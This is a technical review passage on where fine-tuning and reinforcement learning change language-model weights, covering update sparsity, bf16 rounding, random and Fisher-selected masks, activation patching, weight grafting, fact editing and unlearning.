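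Pruning can also find neurons that a skill does depend on. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), removing the roughly 10% of neurons most important for a task made language models specialised for that task fail at it completely, while their performance on unrelated tasks remained largely stable. These neurons therefore pass the tests of necessity and specificity. Fine-tuning with LoRA then restored much of the lost performance without these neurons. The experiment doesn't show whether the earlier specialisation had changed the removed neurons or whether they dated from pretraining, like group C in the Roman numeral example.

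## Sparse updates from reinforcement learning, and the part played by rounding

If fine-tuning often preserves a model's old skills, one reason could be that it leaves most of the weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released language models before and after RL and found that 68.5–96.0% of the weights had not changed. For supervised fine-tuning, the share was only 6–15%.

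The developers of these models had trained all the weights and done nothing to encourage sparsity. The sparsity therefore seemed to be a property of RL, and it seemed that the new skill must be in the weights that had changed.

Nearly every matrix had a similar share of the changed weights, so the changes were not concentrated in a few layers. The exceptions were the small sets of weights that rescale activations between layers, which hardly changed. The ΔW of each matrix averaged 99.2–99.8% of the highest possible rank. Rank here counts directions, and Altaf showed that this count is close to the maximum for most weight deltas. A sparse change can also easily have full rank, as the identity matrix in the first section does.

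### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough for a model to learn the skill. They trained a model as usual and made a mask of the weights that had changed. They repeated the training from the same starting weights, with the same data, settings and number of steps, but set the gradient of every weight outside the mask to zero.

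They did this with DPO, the preference training that Altaf had used, and with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards the intermediate steps of a solution:

| Training | Test | All weights trained | Only the changed weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Average of five tests of logic, science and mathematics | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| PRIME | MATH500, all problems | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| PRIME | MATH500, hardest level | 40.3% | 45.5% |

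The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained models on every test, and their weights were also close. With DPO, 94.0% of the weights were within 0.00001 of those in the fully trained model, and with PRIME, 90.5% were. All were within 0.0001. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same model as full training. This would go further than the lottery ticket hypothesis, which only requires the performance to match.

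The agreement is less impressive than these percentages suggest. The frozen weights necessarily agree, because they are the ones that full training did not change. If 80% of the weights were frozen, an agreement of 94% would mean that 70% of the trained weights matched. Agreement within 0.0001 is also easy to reach, because the learning rate was only 0.0000005. At that rate, an optimiser like Adam needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight by 0.0001.

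The larger gap is that the experiment did not test a random mask of the same size. The experiment shows that the changed weights are sufficient for learning the skill, but other weights might have been sufficient too.

### Do different runs change the same weights?

If RL always changed the same weights, that would be a reason to think those weights are special. For pairs of runs, Mukherjee and colleagues measured what share of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other. If the overlap were due to chance alone, this share would equal the share of all weights that changed in the other run.

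| What differed between the runs | Share of run 1's changed weights also changed in run 2 (by chance) | Share of run 2's changed weights also changed in run 1 (by chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Training data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The overlap was always well above chance, at about 1.6 times the chance level when only the seed differed, 1.8 times when the data differed and 2.6 times when everything differed. The last pair started from a different model, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, there is no sign that runs on the same data share more of their changed weights than runs on different data. One would expect them to share more if the weights belonged to a particular skill.

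Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity to the training data. In RL, a model learns mostly from answers it has just written, to which it already gives a high probability, so it should need to change little. Supervised fine-tuning was also sparse when the examples were the model's own correct answers, leaving 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one model. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the usual penalty for departing from the original model's outputs barely changed the sparsity, which was 68.8% compared with 69.8%.

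Some of these comparisons use models that other groups trained, so the runs could also differ in other ways, such as the learning rate.

### Counting changes in bf16

Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, pointed out that a fixed tolerance is unreliable in bf16, because the spacing between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with their size. Below about 0.002, neighbouring numbers are less than 0.00001 apart, so the tolerance can hide real changes in the stored model. For example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 would count as unchanged.

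How much this matters depends on the model, as an appendix by Mukherjee and colleagues shows. PPO and GRPO are two common RL algorithms, while KTO and SimPO learn from judgements of existing answers, much like DPO:

| Model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
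| Mistral 7B | SimPO | 91.4% | 62.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one. They call a weight unchanged if

|w(after) − w(before)| ≤ 0.001 × the larger of |w(after)| and |w(before)|.

Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 1/256 (about 0.004) of the larger one, so the rule counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored value is exactly the same.

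By this measure, RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged in twelve models, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% unchanged in three. RL still changed a smaller share of the weights, but "a small subnetwork" is a poor description when nearly two thirds of a model's weights have changed. Zhu and colleagues measured different models, so the new range is not purely a correction of the old one. Their two lowest values for RL come from long runs on a mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. *Sparsity Curse* also found that sparsity fell as RL went on.

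The more serious challenge is that the sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights in a 32-bit format, which is much more precise than bf16, removes most of the sparsity without improving performance. A model can therefore learn much the same skill through a sparse weight delta or a dense one.

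### What rounding does to a single step

Miahi and Belilovsky studied the rounding at each training step in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained five language models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on mathematics, using GRPO and a learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value.

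This is possible because training usually keeps two versions of the weights. The optimiser updates a 32-bit copy, and the model computes with that copy rounded to bf16. A small change to the 32-bit copy has no effect on the model's computation until it is large enough to alter the rounded value. By the rule of thumb from the first section, the change must be about 1/256 of the weight.

Take a weight of 0.02. It has to change by about

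0.02 / 256 = 0.000078.

Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, here 0.000003, so this takes

0.000078 / 0.000003 = 26 steps

in the same direction. (The exact spacing between bf16 numbers near 0.02 is 0.000122. The weight only has to cross half of that before it rounds to the next number, which takes about 20 steps.)

If the steps go in random directions, the number needed is roughly squared, as in the previous section's account of fast suppression and slow loss:

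| Size of the weight | Change needed | Steps in one direction | Random steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.000002 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.000008 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 0.000078 | 26 | 680 |
| 0.2 | 0.00078 | 260 | 68,000 |

A single step can change the stored value of a weight only if the weight's magnitude is below about 0.0008. In the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky examined, 95–98% of the weights were larger than this, and the median magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018. Most of the sparsity can therefore be predicted from the weights' magnitudes, without knowing what the model is learning.

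The learning rate matters as much as the size of the weights, because a higher rate shortens every entry in the table. In these experiments, rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable. RL on language models therefore tends to use rates at which rounding hides most of each step, while supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher ones. These different learning rates could account for some of the contrast between the two methods that Mukherjee's group attributed to the data.

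Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AuroraRL*, found similar numbers in other models: 1–3% of the weights changed at each step. For Qwen3-8B, three RL algorithms each changed between 0.93% and 1.06% of the weights per step. As in whole training runs, the changes were spread over almost every matrix.

These figures describe single steps, not a whole run. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of the weights still had the same value after eight steps. If each step had changed a different 1% of the weights, only 92% would have stayed the same. Most of the visible changes must therefore fall on the same weights repeatedly or undo each other. Over hundreds of steps, more and more weights move far enough to show a lasting change.

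If the trainer keeps no 32-bit copy of the weights, an update too small to change the rounded weight is lost instead of being added to the next one. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training directly in bf16 requires higher learning rates to make up for this.

The sparsity is still real, because the model computes with the bf16 weights. A change that rounding removes has no effect on the model's answers, and the changed bf16 weights contain everything that RL added to the released model. But the number of changed weights depends on the number format and the learning rate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes how the same training can change nearly all the 32-bit weights but only about 1% of the bf16 ones.

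### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the weight delta look sparse, but argue that something else determines which weights change visibly. Their theory has three stages, which they call gates.

The first gate keeps each step small. RL makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, so the model's outputs remain close to what they were. The usual measure of the distance between two sets of output probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change Δ in the weights, it is about

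½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. Suppose the divergence is at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction in which the weights move. Then the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ).

This limits how far the weights move but not where. The second gate is the structure of the pretrained model. According to the theory, it steers the change away from the directions in which the matrices act most strongly and towards directions in which a change disturbs the outputs less. The third gate is rounding, which hides the many small changes elsewhere, so weights that moved only slightly appear not to have moved at all.

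#### Strong directions and large weights

One piece of evidence is that RL hardly rotated the strongest singular directions of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. This is what the theory predicts, but it would also follow if the RL updates were simply smaller. If ‖ΔW‖ is the largest singular value of ΔW, the angle θ by which the k strongest directions can rotate satisfies

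sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁),

where σₖ and σₖ₊₁ are neighbouring singular values of the original matrix. A small enough ΔW cannot rotate these directions much, wherever its changes are. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare updates of equal size.

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They reduced each matrix to its strongest directions and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RL changed fewer of these than expected by chance, and more of the weights that were initially small. Again, rounding alone would do something similar, because small weights need fewer steps to show a change and principal weights will often be large.

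They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights while freezing different parts of it. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

| Weights trained | Share of the weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
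| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training the principal weights gave the lowest scores, as the theory predicts. But training the set of weights the theory recommends scored only 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points higher than training a random set of the same size. RL can also train a model along the strong directions, since the 13-parameter updates described earlier act only along them.

### Does rounding explain the overlap?

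The main argument for the second gate is that different runs change overlapping sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, on different data and with different versions of the algorithms. They measured the overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in at least one. The index averaged about 0.58 in the matrices of one layer, compared with 0.43 by chance.

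If two runs each changed 60 of 100 weights independently, we would expect 36 weights to change in both runs and 84 in at least one, for an index of 36/84, or 0.43. An index of 0.58 means that the runs share about 44 changed weights instead of 36. The runs clearly tend to change the same weights, but each still changes about 16 that the other does not.

On a map of one matrix, the shared changes formed stripes along whole rows or columns. The stripes were visible early in training and stayed in the same places as more weights changed. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't produce such a pattern. The optimiser keeps its 32-bit copy, so a weight that training pushes steadily in one direction will eventually show a change. Training must push the weights that never change only weakly or inconsistently.

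This argument holds for steady pushes, but rounding also means that small weights can show a change after fewer steps than large ones. All five runs began with the same weights, so the same small weights could change sooner in every run. To illustrate with invented numbers how much this could matter, suppose that half the weights are small and change visibly in 90% of runs, while the other half are large and change visibly in 30%, and that which weights change is otherwise random.

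| Per 100 weights | Changed in one run | Changed in two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 small weights | 45 | 40.5 |
| 50 large weights | 15 | 4.5 |
| All | 60 | 45 |

Two runs together change 75 different weights, so the Jaccard index is 45/75, or 0.60. That is slightly more than the overlap in the real models, although weight size is the only thing in the example that guides the training towards particular weights.

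The chance level of 0.43 assumes that all weights in a matrix are equally likely to change, so it ignores this effect. A better comparison would be between weights of similar size. If runs on different data still changed the same ones more often than chance would predict, something other than rounding would have to be responsible. The stripes suggest this may be so, unless some rows and columns contain smaller weights.

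Zhu and colleagues tried to test the cause directly by rewriting part of a model without changing what it computes. In an attention layer, one matrix produces a list of numbers and another takes it as input. If the first matrix rotates the list by an orthogonal matrix R and the second rotates it back, the rotations cancel, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The layer's outputs stay the same, but nearly all its weights change.

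They rewrote two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in this way, also reordering the attention heads in one of them, and then trained the model as before. The overlap with a run on the original model fell to the chance level in the rewritten layers and stayed high in all the others.

They take this as proof that the structure of the pretrained model guides the updates. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are small, so the overlap should also fall if rounding is the cause. The test doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show that the set of changed weights depends on how the network is written down. Two models that compute exactly the same thing can learn from the same training and end up with changes in different weights.

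Both sides are probably partly right. Rounding explains why so many weights keep their stored values, and it must produce some of the overlap. These experiments don't settle whether anything else about the pretrained model, beyond the sizes of its weights, also affects which weights change.

### Other sets of weights

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) made the missing comparison with a random mask in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They picked 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and trained with RL. They tried 20 masks for each model and task, and nearly all the runs matched or beat training all the weights. The tasks were mathematics and sorting names alphabetically, and the models had 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. Any two masks had a Jaccard index of about 0.005, the value expected by chance.

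The results held when as little as about 0.05% of the weights were trained, but became much worse at 0.01%. Training only the first or last layer worked less well than training scattered weights. The random masks also made training collapse more often.

If almost any 1% is enough, then the weights that an ordinary run changes pass the sufficiency test without being special. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, seem to contradict this. They chose weights by their Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that Panigrahi and colleagues had used for some of their grafts:

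Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)².

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model itself writes, and the derivative shows how strongly the probability of that answer responds to weight i. Zhang and colleagues computed this once, before any training, and then trained only the most sensitive weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The scores are for MATH500, on which the original model reached 22.7% and full training 56.4%:

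| Share of the weights trained | Most sensitive weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51.4% | 23.9% |
| 1% | 55.0% | 31.1% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 47.6% |

In this experiment, a random 1% recovered only a quarter of the improvement. The results probably disagree because the learning rates differed. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0000005 for every set of weights. Adewuyi and colleagues raised the rate from 0.000001 for full training to 0.0001 for a random 1%, and higher still for smaller sets. Random masks also needed unusually high rates in Xu and Zhang's experiments, whereas sensitive weights can have the same effect with smaller changes. Sensitive weights are thus easier to train, but other weights can learn the skill too.

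The sensitive weights were also where the largest gradients were. Before training, the most sensitive 1% contained 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average gradient of a weight obeys

|gᵢ| ≤ s × √Fᵢ,

where s depends on the rewards or the training examples but not on the individual weight. A weight to which the model's answers are insensitive therefore gets a small average gradient, in supervised fine-tuning as well as in RL.

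They also suggest why so many weights are insensitive when a model learns from its own answers. After "She drank a cup of", the likely next words include "tea" and "coffee". A weight that raises the scores of both by the same amount hardly changes how the model chooses between them, because the probabilities depend on the differences between scores. They found that the average sensitivity per word under the model's actual probabilities was only 16% of what it would be if all words were equally likely. This supports the earlier idea that sparsity is linked to training on text close to the model's own.

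However, AdamW can move an insensitive weight as far as a sensitive one, so a small gradient does not necessarily mean a small change. The proof covers average gradients in a single step, and Zhang and colleagues note that a theory of the final changes would also have to account for the optimiser and random variation.

### A footprint of the pretrained model

Three results suggest that the set of weights training visibly changes reflects the pretrained model more than the new skill. Training runs on different data visibly change overlapping sets of weights. Rewriting a layer without altering what it computes shifts the visible changes to different weights. Before the model had received any reward, Zhang and colleagues could already find weights that were good to train.

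Updates with similar footprints can also change the weights differently, as in McClendon's two specialists for easy and hard app tasks. *Sparsity Curse* compared the weight deltas of RL models layer by layer and reports that they do not converge on shared main directions, whereas those of supervised models do.

To find which weight changes belong to a skill, researchers would have to rule out those that any similar training makes to the same model. They could train the original model on another subject, or with rewards unrelated to the answers, using the same learning rate, optimiser and number of steps. Weights that also change in these runs are poor candidates for the location of the skill. Researchers could then run the other tests on the remaining weights, starting with whether copying them into the original model gives it the skill.

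## Copying components compared with tracing activations: new facts and reasoning

A graft can also consist of whole matrices or layers instead of scattered weights. A model has few enough of these that researchers can test them one at a time, without a search that might itself build the skill. An older method copies activations instead of weights, and it often identifies different parts of the same model than grafting does.

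### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a version called causal tracing. In their example, a language model continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but put back the undisturbed activations at one word in a few neighbouring layers. They measure what share of the lost probability returns:

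tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy)).

A large effect shows that the answer depends on information in these activations, but an earlier layer may have produced that information. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers. For the tenth layer,

h₁₀ = h₉ + f₁₀(h₉),

where h₉ is the list that arrives and f₁₀(h₉) is what the layer adds. The list h₁₀ therefore contains the contributions of all ten layers. Copying it into another run brings all of them along and overwrites everything that run had computed up to this point. Copying only f₁₀(h₉) leaves the earlier contributions in place, but this output depends on h₉, so it may just amplify what earlier layers found.

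An invented model with four layers shows the difference. Its running list is a single number, the score of a newly learned answer, which stays at 0 in the original model. Fine-tuning changed only layer 2, which now adds 5. Layer 4 has always added as much as it receives, so it doubles the score. The last three columns give the final score in the original model after someone copies one thing into it from the fine-tuned model:

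| Layer | Score after this layer in the fine-tuned model | Copy the running score | Copy only what the layer adds | Copy the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Copying the running score makes layer 3 look important, although layer 3 does nothing. Copying only what each layer adds corrects this, but still attributes half the effect to layer 4, whose weights never changed. Of the three methods, only copying weights identifies layer 2 alone.

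Copying weights also has a weakness, because the copied weights receive the original model's activations instead of the fine-tuned model's. If a changed layer works only on activations that another changed layer produces, it will look useless when copied alone.

### Two routes to a new fact

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, combined the two approaches in a method called dynamic weight grafting. It copies weights, but the model uses them only at chosen positions in the text. The method processes a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

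1. If the researchers have chosen this position, replace the chosen components with their fine-tuned versions.
2. Run the model on the token and store the numbers that later positions can look up through attention.
3. Put the original weights back and go on to the next token.

Information that the fine-tuned weights produce at one word can reach a later word, even if the model processes the later word with its original weights.

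Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four language models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion weights on 1,000 invented films, each with two real actors. They described each film in several ways, which gave almost 10,000 training examples. They then tested whether a model could name the second actor after a prompt such as "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with". In their first experiments, they switched all the weights at a position together:

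| Graft | "Sarah Alexander" | "starred in a movie" | "with" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | Fine-tuned | Original | Original |
| Last position only | Original | Original | Fine-tuned |
| Name and last position | Fine-tuned | Original | Fine-tuned |
| Everything else | Original | Fine-tuned | Original |

An answer counted as correct if the start of the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. Using fine-tuned weights at the name and the last position recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned accuracy in all four models. Using them at all the other positions recovered almost none, although in this prompt those positions cover four words instead of three.

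Using the fine-tuned weights at only one of the two positions was sometimes enough to produce the right answer. At the last position alone, they gave 53% accuracy in Gemma, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. At the name alone, they gave 28% in GPT-2 XL. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, the conference version of the paper, calls the two routes "enrichment" and "recall". In enrichment, the model adds information about the co-star while it processes the name, and the original weights can use that information at the last position. In recall, the activations at the name contain nothing about the new film, but the fine-tuned weights at the last position still produce the co-star.

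The models depended on these routes to different degrees. In three of them, using the original weights at the last position and the fine-tuned weights everywhere else brought accuracy close to zero, so the last position passes the necessity test. GPT-2 XL was much more accurate with the same combination of weights.

The top-five measure makes the single routes look stronger than they are. For recall in Gemma, Nief and colleagues print five randomly chosen examples. The right name is in the top five in four of them but ranks first in only one. In another of the four, the right name counts as correct with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" has 90%. The single routes were weaker when the researchers used a lower learning rate and mixed in ordinary text, but the overall pattern stayed the same. It also stayed the same with invented actors and with real films whose casts they had shuffled.

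The last word of the prompt, "with", is also part of the phrase about starring together, so the recall might have depended on that phrase rather than on the position. To check this, the researchers used a question whose answer begins "An actor named" and found that the last position still mattered.

#### Which matrices recall the fact

These grafts show at which positions the fine-tuned weights are needed, but not which weights matter, because the model uses the same matrices at every position. A language model trained on "A starred with B" usually doesn't learn to name A when given B, and Nief and colleagues used this to find which matrices matter. They trained one version of each model on the pairs in one order and another on both orders. Both versions learned to answer this kind of question, but only the second learned the reversed pairs.

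They then copied components of the second version into the first at the last position. In Gemma and Llama, copying the feed-forward matrices and the attention output matrix was nearly enough. The output matrix writes what attention has collected into the running list, and leaving it out lowered accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. Most of the effect came from the last quarter of the layers. The matrices that determine which earlier words the model attends to made little difference.

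A further test used a hybrid of three models. The original model supplied most of the weights. A model trained on other films supplied the attention weights at the name and at the last position. Only the output and feed-forward matrices at the last position came from a model that had learned the tested pairs. The hybrid reached 63% accuracy for Gemma and 34% for Llama, so those matrices can supply the new fact by themselves if the model can already do the task.

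Earlier experiments found that switching off attention harms the recall of facts more than switching off the feed-forward matrices. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to the information that such interventions destroy. Copying weights between two versions of a model is also a narrower test, because it tests only what differs between them. Switching off attention damages old and new facts alike, like removing group C in the Roman numeral example, because a model needs attention to bring any fact about a name to the end of the sentence.

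### Both methods on the same task

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two methods directly. They took a base model and its instruction-tuned version, mainly Llama-3.2-3B, and looked for the components that make it follow instructions such as answering in capital letters. To measure whether the model had registered the instruction, they compared the tuned model's activations with and without it. The average difference gave a direction v. If s is the similarity between a model's activation and v, the effect of a component c is

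(s(base with c copied in) − s(base)) / (s(tuned) − s(base)).

They calculated this twice on the same prompts, once copying c's weights from the tuned model and once copying its activation. For the capital-letters instruction, activation patching mostly selected attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) in the middle layers. Copying weights mostly selected neurons in the early layers, and the two selections overlapped little.

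Switching off a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. The early neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons produce the signal, while the heads collect it and pass it on. To check this, they traced which neurons supplied each of the top 20 heads. For the capital-letters instruction, an average of 51% of these neurons were also in the weight-based selection. Across six instructions, the average was 35%.

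This fits the invented model, in which layer 4 is important for the result without containing anything new. But the sufficiency test is biased towards the neurons, because the researchers had chosen them for their effect when copied. The researchers may also have missed part of what attention learned, because they copied only two of each head's four matrices, leaving out the two that heads share in some models. Copying each neuron's weights separately would have taken about 25 hours even for the smallest model, so for neurons they mainly used a gradient estimate. For that model, 80% of the estimate's top 1,000 neurons were also in the top 1,000 found by actual copying, but the overlap was only about half for the two larger models.

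### Layers from a reasoning model

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* tested whether copying a few neighbouring layers can transfer a broader skill. The researchers used six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion weights, each set with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to reason at length. To choose the layers, they measured how similar the activations at each point in the network were to those at every other point. They picked the block of layers, 15–35% of the total, where this pattern of similarities differed most between the base and reasoning models. Then they copied all the weights in this block from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one, without further training.

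Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on 87 problems from MATH500, by 4.2 on AIME 2024 and by 5.1 on AIME 2025. The researchers had used the 87 problems to choose the blocks, so they also tested the grafts on the other 413 problems in MATH500:

| Model | Instruction-tuned | With the graft | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 85.5% | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5% | 85.5% | 93.0% |
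| Ministral 8B | 89.6% | 90.3% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B | 50.1% | 53.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4% | 82.6% | 93.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.0% | 91.0% | 90.6% |

In the two Qwen models and Llama, where the reasoning model was much better than the instruction-tuned one, the graft transferred only 10–21% of the difference. The chosen layers are therefore far from sufficient for the whole skill.

The position of the copied layers mattered, however. The researchers moved a block of the same width through each model and copied the layers at each position. Blocks that did not overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average, and accuracy rose as the overlap increased. The chosen block did better than the average of the other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero in ten of them.

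Blocks centred on the layers whose weights had changed most also did worse than the chosen blocks in all 18 combinations. Across layers, the size of the weight change was almost uncorrelated with the change in the activation pattern (median correlation −0.014). Here too, the largest weight changes were a poor guide to the useful ones.

A graft can add a skill, but it can also do damage if the surrounding layers don't work with it. With the chosen blocks, the models still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% for blocks with no overlap. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%. Part of the advantage therefore comes from doing less damage, and some positions may tolerate copied layers better. Copying the same layers from a model trained on something other than reasoning would help separate the effect of position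 from the transfer of a reasoning skill. The researchers also say that isolating changes specific to reasoning would require comparisons with other kinds of training.

The grafts also made the models write longer solutions, which alone might have raised accuracy. To check this, the researchers made five of the original instruction-tuned models continue by adding "Wait" whenever they stopped early. On the 87 problems, this worked better than the graft for two of the models at the shorter of two target lengths. On the AIME problems, the graft was better for four of the five, so longer answers don't explain all of the graft's effect.

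An experiment with a medical model gave clearer evidence of sufficiency and also tested removal. Copying layers 13–18 from a medical version of Llama into its instruction-tuned parent raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Replacing the same layers in the medical model with the parent's did not reduce its accuracy, which was 73.8% after the swap. These layers are largely sufficient for the improvement but not necessary, like group A in the Roman numeral example.

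Researchers can divide a model by type of matrix instead of by layer. *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (2025) merged, froze and destroyed different types of matrix and concluded that the attention output matrices are critical for reasoning, though it covered few models and based some of its conclusions on qualitative judgements. Nief and colleagues also found these matrices important for recalling new facts, so their role may not be specific to reasoning.

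### Why tracing does not show where to edit

If activation patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, using 652 facts it had learned in pretraining. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true statement with a false one, such as a statement that places a Spanish university in Sweden.

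For each fact, they measured the tracing effect in different layers. They then edited one layer at a time with ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix so that the model gives the false answer. If p is the probability of the false answer, the success of an edit is

(p(after) − p(before)) / (1 − p(before)).

At layer 6, where people normally use ROME on this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. A larger tracing effect therefore did not mean a more successful edit. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits in layers 4–9 changed them successfully.

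The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. This comparison is limited because ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little variation among those layers to explain. But the result also held for editing methods and goals with more varied success, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these experiments, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. Tests with GPT-2 XL and another collection of facts supported the same conclusion.

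This is consistent with the weight-copying results, because the experiments measure different things. Activation patching shows where information about a fact is present and affects the answer. Copying weights tests where training wrote the fact. Editing tests where someone can overwrite it. In the invented model, training wrote the new answer into layer 2 and layer 4 amplifies it, but an editor can cancel it by making layer 3 subtract 5. The edit doesn't have to remove layer 2's contribution, because later layers receive the sum.

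Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to do so. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a copying task in which the first layer's attention normally provides the answer, but activation patching showed that the second layer's attention can also provide it if it receives the right inputs. So a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored, just as Park and Cho's edits did not show where a skill is stored. Because GPT-J learned its facts in pretraining, Hase and colleagues had no weight delta for testing where training had stored them.

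#### When the original location does matter

Location may matter more when the aim is to erase a fact rather than change the answer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this with models whose facts they had stored in known weights. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights they were using. When training on text about a group's members, they updated only that group's weights. They updated all the weights when training on ordinary text.

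Boglioni and colleagues then tested existing methods for making a model forget some of these people. The methods worked well when judged by the models' answers, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks could recover the information. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it erased the information and resisted these attacks much better. Changing other weights can hide a fact without removing its original trace, much as fine-tuning can hide an old skill.

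Other results on forgetting are mixed. *SoK* (2025), a review of such methods, describes experiments in which changing random regions worked as well as changing those chosen by localisation. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that localisation often has a large reported advantage over random choice in applications, and suggests this is because the applications mostly deal with factual knowledge in the feed-forward matrices. Such comparisons depend on what counts as forgetting, since a method can pass a test of the model's answers but fail against an attack.

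In Boglioni's models, the facts were in known places because the researchers had restricted the training. Ordinary training may spread a fact over weights that also serve other purposes. Erasing the fact precisely would then be harder, even for someone who knew every weight involved.

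## Spatial reasoning in vision-language models: which layers had to change

In a vision-language model, a new skill could be located in any of three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small network called the projector converts these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the question. If training improves the answers to spatial questions, the encoder may be capturing more information from the picture, or the language model may be making better use of what the encoder already captured.

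### From games to visual mathematics

The Snake experiment leaves this open, because Xie and colleagues report which abilities improved and not which weight changes were responsible. Some of their comparisons narrow it down, however:

| Training on Snake | Visual mathematics | Geometry | Three-dimensional blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| RL with pictures and text | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
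| RL with text only | 48.5% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

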